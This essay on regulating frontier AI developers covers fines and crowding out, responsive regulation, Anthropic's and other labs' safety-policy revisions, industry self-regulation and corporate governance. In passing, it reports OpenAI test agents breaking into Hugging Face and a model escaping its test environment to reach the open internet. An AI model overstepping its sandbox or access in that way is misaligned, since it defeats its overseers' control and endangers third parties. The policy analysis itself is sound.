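The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre per week.

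| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres, fined in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres, never fined | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to the teachers to arrive on time, but the fine made extra care a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation that does not depend on a sense of obligation. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared a severe one, such as the centre excluding their child. When the centre charged only a small fine, they learned that the penalty was mild. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

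In terms of the compliance condition, the first explanation is that the fine lowered $m$, and the second is that it lowered the penalty parents expected. If the problem is lost goodwill, a regulator should explain the moral reason for the rule and avoid anything that looks like a price. If the problem is what the fine signals about later penalties, the regulator should make sure that a modest first fine does not convince developers that nothing worse will follow. Either way, a small penalty can be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini saw something similar with rewards when they asked people to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered no money for correct answers.

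### When crowding out happens

Later studies of late parents have not repeated the Haifa result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 municipal after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and had explained the trouble lateness caused staff, rather than its cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin plausibly attribute the different result to these features, but the town introduced them all together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. Lateness was also rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6% of pickups, compared with roughly 5% in the Haifa centres that introduced the fine.

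In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. In the initial results, fines reduced expected lateness and did not change how people judged lateness morally. People's predictions about their own behavior are weaker evidence than what the Haifa parents actually did, but the finding should make us cautious about assuming that the Haifa result applies to people in general.

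Experiments in Bowles's review suggest that people resent a penalty most when it serves the person imposing it. In one, an "investor" gave money to a "trustee", said how much he wanted back and could threaten a fine. Using the threat reduced what trustees returned by 8% when the investor asked for an equal split of the gains, and by 38% when he asked for most of them. In another experiment, punishment by fellow group members who had nothing to gain worked well, apparently because it made people who had contributed little feel ashamed.

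Villagers in rural Colombia who depended on a forest played a game in which they could overuse one. In some groups, members could talk to each other, while other groups faced inspections and a fine too small to make restraint profitable. The fined groups started out making choices close to the best for everyone, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that could talk.

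Incentives can also strengthen goodwill. Students at Hokkaido University cooperated more once they knew that others who did not cooperate would be punished, even though the threat to others did not change their own payoffs. They seem to have wanted to cooperate but not to be taken advantage of. Many AI developers say they are in the same position. If a developer would willingly run a slow safety test as long as its rivals had to run it too, its $m$ rises when the regulator enforces the rule against everyone else.

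These experiments involved parents, students and villagers, with small sums at stake. A frontier developer has lawyers and shareholders, and billions of dollars at risk, and it is unknown how much a penalty would reduce its goodwill. The lesson that probably transfers best is that people resent a penalty more when whoever imposes it benefits. A government agency does not usually profit from the fines it imposes, which should limit resentment. But if developers believe that a competitor shaped the rule to hold them back, they may react more like the trustee facing a greedy investor.

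### Starting with persuasion

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose a way to keep penalties available without leading with them. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed managers and watched inspections in several industries, including coal mining and nursing homes. Some managers cared only about money. Others set a minimum standard of care and maximised profit within that limit, while many church and charitable homes gave the best care they could until the money ran out. Ayres and Braithwaite also describe people who act responsibly only until the money at stake passes a threshold, which is $m$ in the compliance condition. The same manager could be conscientious one month and ruthless the next, so a regulator would be unwise to sort developers permanently into good and bad.

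They recommend a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. The regulator begins with persuasion, punishes companies that exploit this, and forgives them once they comply. Persuasion avoids insulting people who already want to do right, and the prospect of punishment gives everyone else a reason to listen. The regulator's responses form an "enforcement pyramid". In one version, the steps from the base up are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and permanent loss of the licence.

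The intermediate steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic power often can't use it. Taking a television station off the air over a minor offence is politically impossible, and the station knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite also expect that the more severe the top sanction is, the less often the regulator will need it. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group with enormous powers that they hardly used. It could not measure whether those regulators achieved more than others, so this part of the theory was still a hypothesis when Ayres and Braithwaite wrote.

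Starting with persuasion also has practical advantages. It takes fewer resources than prosecution, and a mine inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Persuasion also brings in more information. In the nursing homes Braithwaite studied in the United States and Australia, staff gave inspectors a useful tip in nearly every inspection, but confrontational inspectors learned little. Such tips would be valuable in AI, where most of the people who know that a company skipped a test work for that company.

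Persuasion still depends on punishing the few firms that try to evade the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his work at the US agency that controlled prices during the Second World War. He estimated that about 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions of wartime shops and factories, but the large middle group resembles the Hokkaido students.

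### When one violation could be catastrophic

Tit-for-tat has a drawback that its supporters regard as small. A regulator who starts out trusting a company that always cheats loses "only once", in the words of the political scientist John Scholz, whom Ayres and Braithwaite quote. A developer with an $m$ of zero faces no penalty for its first breach, so it commits one. In a nursing home this may mean some weeks of bad care before the regulator responds, but with an AI model that can help someone build a biological weapon, it could mean a disaster that no later sanction would undo. If a breach carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion, the expected loss to the public would be $5 billion, or ten times what the developer gained in the example.

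Ayres and Braithwaite identify two situations that strain their own strategy. In the first, a company that cares only about profit deals with the regulator once and will cheat because there is no later encounter. In the second, a company is so irrational that fines do not change its behavior, so the regulator must be able to close it down. A catastrophic breach resembles the first situation, even when the regulator and the developer have dealt with each other for years, because there may be no encounter after it.

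Escalation could still work on the smaller failures that come before a disaster. A regulator could respond gently to the first late report or weak security control, and much more firmly to the second. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without causing a catastrophe, and a regulator using an enforcement pyramid could have treated that as a reason to move up a step. This approach depends on serious breaches usually following minor ones that outsiders can see, so it offers little protection if the first visible sign is the disaster itself.

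The regulator should restrict irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, from the start. Drug regulators were among the Australian regulators with large, seldom-used powers. They could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent a fortune developing it. Officials with that power can be friendly and patient because the dangerous step has not happened yet. For AI, requiring approval only at release would not be enough, because the model in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased. Some tests would need approval too.

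Moving up the pyramid also takes time. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to give plenty of warning before each step, so that companies see the process as fair. If the five steps above persuasion took two months each, a developer could release several new models before it lost its licence. A regulator could skip steps when the danger is great, but it would have to announce this in advance or lose some of its reputation for fairness. The threat at the top of the pyramid may also not be credible. A government that thinks it is racing another country might be as reluctant to suspend its leading AI developer as to take a popular television station off the air.

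### What rules for knaves can waste

Economists use the term "motivated agents" for workers who care about what their organisation achieves as well as what it pays them. In a model by the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, an employer can get more effort from such workers with smaller bonuses. A simple version shows why. Success is worth $\pi$ to the employer and $\theta$ to the worker, who also receives a bonus $b$ if the project succeeds. The chance of success equals the worker's effort $e$, which costs the worker $e^2/2$. The worker then chooses $e = b + \theta$, and the most profitable bonus for the employer is

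$$b = \frac{\pi - \theta}{2}$$

With $\pi = 0.8$, a worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.4 and makes an effort of 0.4. A worker with $\theta = 0.4$ gets a bonus of 0.2 and makes an effort of 0.6. If the employer offered both workers 0.4, it would overpay the second. If the bigger bonus also destroyed that worker's own motivation, effort would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 even though the bonus had doubled.

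Unlike an employer, a regulator wants safety more than it wants to save money, but ignoring developers' motives could still have drawbacks. Inspectors would spend as much time on developers that need little watching as on those that need a lot, and detailed rules could take up time that a developer's safety researchers would have spent looking for dangers the rules don't cover. Some of those researchers may have chosen their employer for its stated mission, and a fine on the company gives them no new reason to care about safety.

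Even a company that seeks only profit can benefit from staff who have other motives. Braithwaite came across an unusually profitable American nursing-home company whose senior managers told staff not to worry about money. The managers believed that wealthy residents would come to a home where staff did whatever a resident needed, and that profits would follow. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan on this kind of paradox. Heavy-handed rules could damage such a culture at an AI developer, and its owners might regret the loss too.

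Compulsion can also weaken the rewards of a good reputation. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (2018) argues that society's esteem can restrain companies where markets and law fall short, but that this esteem depends on what people believe a company's intentions are. Good deeds earn little esteem if people think they were done for reputation. Once the law requires a safety test, outsiders can infer almost nothing about a developer's intentions from seeing it run the test. This is a reason to set legal minimums that developers can visibly exceed, but it does not justify leaving an essential test voluntary.

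Le Grand prefers what he calls a robust policy, one that appeals to knights and knaves alike. His example is a pair of British schemes that helped family doctors pay for better surgeries. The improvements helped patients and, because the doctors owned the buildings, also made their property more valuable. Spending through the schemes came to £6,500 per doctor a year, compared with £620 on doctors' premises in health centres. Buying and improving a building costs more than maintaining one, so the gap overstates the effect of ownership. A public grant towards protecting AI models from theft might work similarly, because good security keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and also protects the developer's most valuable property. A robust policy for holding back a finished model is much harder to find, because holding it back costs the developer revenue and gives it little in return.

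## Voluntary promises and what companies did with them

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law requires and that its maker can usually revise. Companies are less likely to resent a promise than a fine because they choose to make it, and a promise can cover conduct that a statute could not define. But if a company later regrets its promise, only pressure from other people might make the company keep it.

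### How a promise can bind its maker

That pressure can come through reputation, staff, customers and the law. A company that breaks a promise attracts criticism it would have avoided if it had not made one. Employees who joined because of a promise can complain or leave when managers ignore it. Business customers can choose a supplier with strong safeguards or require those safeguards in a contract. Regulators can treat a false statement about a company's practices as deception, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in its privacy case against Google. Legislators also find it easier to require what companies already say they do.

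A company's power to revise its promises weakens all of these checks. Once a promise has been revised, critics can no longer point to a breach and must argue about whether the change was justified. Unhappy employees have no text to cite, and customers keep only what they wrote into their contracts. A company that publishes its new policy before acting on it has probably deceived nobody, and a law that makes companies follow their own policies applies to whichever version is in force.

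We can add this to the earlier condition for when a developer complies. Let $g$ again be the gain from a breach and $m$ the developer's goodwill. The developer can break the promise at an expected cost $B$, or revise it first at a cost $R$. It keeps the promise only if

$$m + \min(B, R) \ge g$$

Suppose that, in millions of dollars, $g$ is 500, $m$ is 200 and $B$ is 400. The developer will not break its promise, because $m$ and $B$ add up to 600, which is more than $g$. But if revising the promise costs only 100, its reasons to comply add up to 300, and it revises. Raising the cost of revision, for instance by making the company announce changes months ahead, would do more to prevent this than harsher criticism of breaches, which would make no difference.

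Companies can also have good reasons to revise their safety policies. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew which safeguards would work, and a developer that could never correct mistakes in its policy would promise very little.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

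The first version of Anthropic's promise allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception so that a rival's ordinary carelessness could be enough. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

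The clause was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

| Date | Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Commitment to pause, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Wider exception; maximum interval between full tests rises from three months to six |
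| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No pause commitment; new roadmaps and risk reports |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Fewer staff certain to see unredacted risk reports; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

Some of these changes followed small failures to comply. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates includes a list from October 2024 of places where the company had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between rounds of tests, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The explanation is plausible, and few companies volunteer such a list. Still,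 Anthropic itself decided how much the missed deadline mattered and what the new one should be.

The policy did change what Anthropic did. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that block requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, although it could not show that its models had definitely crossed the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy, because many teams with other priorities had to cooperate. This is an insider's judgement, but it describes how a promise could work without punishment from outsiders.

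### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments are to at least maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and to publish a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if those add significant risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public targets for security and other safety work, which are "not hard commitments".

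The industry recommendations are much stricter. At each danger threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For the most advanced models, this would probably require security that could resist many state-backed thieves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, although it promises delays in an appendix for some situations that depend on competitors.

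Anthropic's existing safeguards did not get weaker, but Williams and Freund describe the effect as a change in the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not do the same. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead.

#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Race models partly support this collective action argument. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slowed down alone achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. That is still a large benefit to the public, and a company that values its place at the frontier has a reason to understate it.

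Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to reach the required security in time unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down almost as much, and he did not think it should. The company had therefore come to think that keeping its promise would be a mistake, and promises matter most in that situation.

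Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The evidence was often unclear enough for Anthropic to avoid admitting it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so much time that better models had arrived before the results.

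Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Nothing suggests that the judgement was dishonest, but even a company with good motives would have felt pressure to reach that conclusion, and outsiders could not tell how much the pressure influenced it.

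The problem arises because the same company measures the danger and faces the consequences of finding it. Version 3.0 largely removes those consequences, which makes it easier for the company to be candid but also means that it can report a high risk without having to act.

#### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding. Some say employees had assured them it was, and some say they made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky expected this reaction. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post giving his own views, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

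Anthropic followed the procedure it had set for changing the policy, published the new text and explained it at length. But a reader of the May 2025 summary would have expected a pause if safeguards fell short, and the footnote qualifying this was much less prominent. If a company benefits, for example in recruitment, from people believing its promise is stronger than it is, it has some duty to correct them before the promise becomes inconvenient. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to do so.

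They have mixed views of the rewrite. At first they disliked it, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that justifies deployment despite finding the risk too high will not get the same reaction. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra transparency, and that Anthropic will still be "grading its own homework".

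They came to see dropping the commitment more favourably after comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would mean losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and say why. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

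This reasoning is sound if Anthropic was never going to pause, as Williams and Freund already suspected, but it does not show that the company had to give up so much. Williams and Freund suggest several promises it could have added that would be easy to keep, including minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals and a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would help because a company can keep them whatever its rivals do.

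We can infer little about motives from the rewrite, because neither a company convinced that its research made the world safer nor one that mainly wanted revenue would have wanted to be bound to stop.

#### After the commitment had gone

Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, to request an outside review of a risk report. The July version, 3.4, requires the company to give fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. It had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Either reason may be valid, but the change reduces the number of people who could notice that a public report had left out something important.

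The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target. The company had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was not trivial, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

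In November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to make staffing and technical changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the training delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the share price rose on the news, but one movement in a volatile market is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

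OpenAI also voluntarily halted training and testing of its most advanced models in September 2026, after one escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after concluding that the model failed its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. Its decision on Astra is good evidence that a company's own rules can sometimes stop a product.

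Anthropic's pause shows that a developer may pause without having promised to, so we can't credit every pause to a safety policy. Without a promise, the public has to rely on the company's judgement next time. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop", but no outsider could check whether the company had stopped believing it.

### How other developers revised their policies

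Other companies have also changed their policies, and not always by weakening their promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 allowed the company to deploy only models whose remaining risk it rated "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list of risks it tracked and replaced the four-step scale with two thresholds, "high" and "critical". It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

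Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Its February 2025 revision presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic took much the same position a year later and received far more criticism, probably because it had promised more. In September 2025 Google DeepMind kept its promises conditional but added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of AI.

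In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk and not to release any model at the "high" level. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This definition could weaken the promise without any change to the text, because Meta's model might no longer qualify as critical if a rival had already released one that could do the same harm.

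xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025, missed its own deadline of three months for a final version, and released one that August. The final text contained numbers, which most such policies lack. One was a requirement that a model lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A precise promise is easier to check than a vague one, but in this case keeping it would not have reassured many people.

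### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

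OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy. Eleven companies scored zero for this and none scored more than two thirds. The study gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible given these scores.

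Companies also did poorly at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34.4%, with half scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government. Scores for labelling AI-generated sound and images averaged 92.2%, but half of the companies got the credit automatically because they made no models that produced either.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The scorers gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some signatories hardly developed models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score can also mislead, because the scorers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did other things that worked against the same goal. Parts of the commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were so vague that nobody could say exactly what would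 break them.

The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, compared with about 40% for the rest. Companies that signed in the first round did better than those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the good conduct might have happened without the promises.

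There is little newer evidence on compliance. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated the design of AI laboratories' voluntary commitments "failing" on four of six tests drawn from political theory, including accountability. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, for example, no outside body could demand a justification or impose a consequence. These ratings are one person's judgment, and they cover what outsiders could do more than how the laboratories behaved.

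President Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a new accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is more specific than much of the 2023 text and targets companies close to the frontier, two of the improvements that Wang and colleagues had recommended. Their other recommendation was public verification. But the accord lets companies choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and it sets no penalties, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

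### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Older industries have longer records of policing themselves. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to accept. For years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association rarely used its power to expel members.

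Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They found no evidence that joining made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for. Companies that joined differed from those that did not, which makes any comparison uncertain. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme.

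American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, a belief that gave Joseph Rees the title of his 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant and rates what they find. It kept the ratings from the public but revealed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor rating was humiliating.

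Embarrassment alone did not always get plant owners to fix safety problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not act. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Much of the influence of INPO's private criticism came from the threat that the regulator would close a plant.

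Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell sharply during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can fully separate the two effects.

| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | Frontier AI promises, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Inspectors from across the industry | The company and evaluators it chooses |
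| Penalty for falling short | Rarely any | Disgrace among peers and higher insurance costs | Bad publicity and unhappy staff |
| Regulator in the background | Pollution laws, but no enforcement of the codes | Can close a plant | Some reporting laws; no US agency licenses frontier models |
| Rivalry between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are only a few of them, they understand each other's work, and one company's accident can damage the rest, as the outcry over OpenAI's test agents breaking into Hugging Face showed. The signatories of the 2026 accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

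AI developers compete with one another, which is a serious difference from the nuclear operators that formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most American electricity companies in the 1980s were monopolies in their own territories, so they lost nothing by warning another operator about a faulty valve. An AI developer that shares a safety problem may reveal how its models work, and one that stops to fix the problem may lose customers to the companies it warned. An INPO for AI would therefore probably need a regulator that could halt training or releases, even more than INPO needed one that could close a reactor.

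## Company structures meant to protect a safety mission

A company can easily revise a safety policy because the people who want to change it usually control its wording. Founders who want a firmer commitment can change who controls the company. They can put a charity in charge, limit what investors earn, write a public purpose into the company's charter, or let people with no financial stake choose its directors.

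Such structures can make a promise harder to revise. In the earlier example, a developer dropped a promise because it stood to gain $500 million and lose only $300 million, made up of $200 million in goodwill and $100 million in the cost of revising the promise. If a company structure had raised the cost of revision to $400 million, the total loss would have been $600 million, more than the gain, and the developer would have kept the promise.

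A company's structure can also give safety decisions to people who would gain less from breaking the rules. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A $10 fall in the share price costs each of them $2.4 billion on paper, or $480 million excluding the 80% they have pledged to give away, while a trustee who owns no shares loses nothing.

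### Four devices and their weak points

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints a business's directors. The charity's directors choose their own successors, so investors in the business cannot vote them out. In Denmark, foundations own many ordinary companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, report that such companies generally do as well financially as others, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social record, but it is also favourable. However, few of these companies need to raise tens of billions of dollars from outsiders while competing with a rival.

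A capped-profit company limits what investors can earn and passes the rest to a charity. OpenAI adopted this form in 2019 and capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment. Investors gain nothing from profit beyond the cap, but below it they have the same financial incentives as any other shareholder.

A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires it to report on its progress at least every two years but doesn't require an independent audit. Shareholders can sue over neglect of the purpose if they own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* At a company worth $2 trillion, $2 million is a millionth of the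 stock, so many investors would qualify. People who own no shares cannot sue on this ground, even if the company endangers them.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the law would do little to stop a company from using its public purpose as a pretext while pursuing profit. That seems right, but public benefit corporation status does protect directors who want to put safety first. Anthropic has told investors that its directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider all three interests. A Delaware judge also ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation need not take the highest reasonable price when it is for sale.

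The fourth device is a trust whose trustees elect some or all of the directors. Anthropic is the only frontier developer that has one.

| Device | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change the arrangement | What unhappy investors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | State attorneys general | The charity's board, unless an attorney general objects | Withhold money or fund a rival |
| Capped profit | The charity that receives the surplus | The charity and the investors, by agreement | Refuse to invest until the cap goes |
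| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders with enough stock | Directors and a majority of votes, unless the charter says otherwise | Vote out the directors or sell |
| Anthropic's trust, on its 2023 terms | The company and large long-term stockholders | Trustees with others' consent, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | Gather a supermajority or sell |

A company's purpose can also change or disappear without opposition. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter described AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's "long term benefit". The change may be harmless, but both phrases are so broad that a court would struggle to find a breach of either. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, but few people noticed for more than a year.

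### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to fund its work with donations. These fell short, so in 2019 it created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it.

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, and no court reversed the decision. But according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

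The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make anyone stay at OpenAI or keep funding it. They also gave the staff almost no details of what Altman had done. A board that could name a specific danger might have kept more of the staff's support, so the episode does not prove that every such board would lose.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On 28 October 2025 it completed a different restructuring, which made the business a public benefit corporation and removed the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%.

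The attorneys general attached conditions. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

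OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have the usual, less strict duty to balance the two. The effect of OpenAI's rule depends heavily on who decides whether a question is about safety, because some decisions, such as when to release a product, affect both safety and revenue. When the deal closed, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so for most purposes they were supervising themselves.

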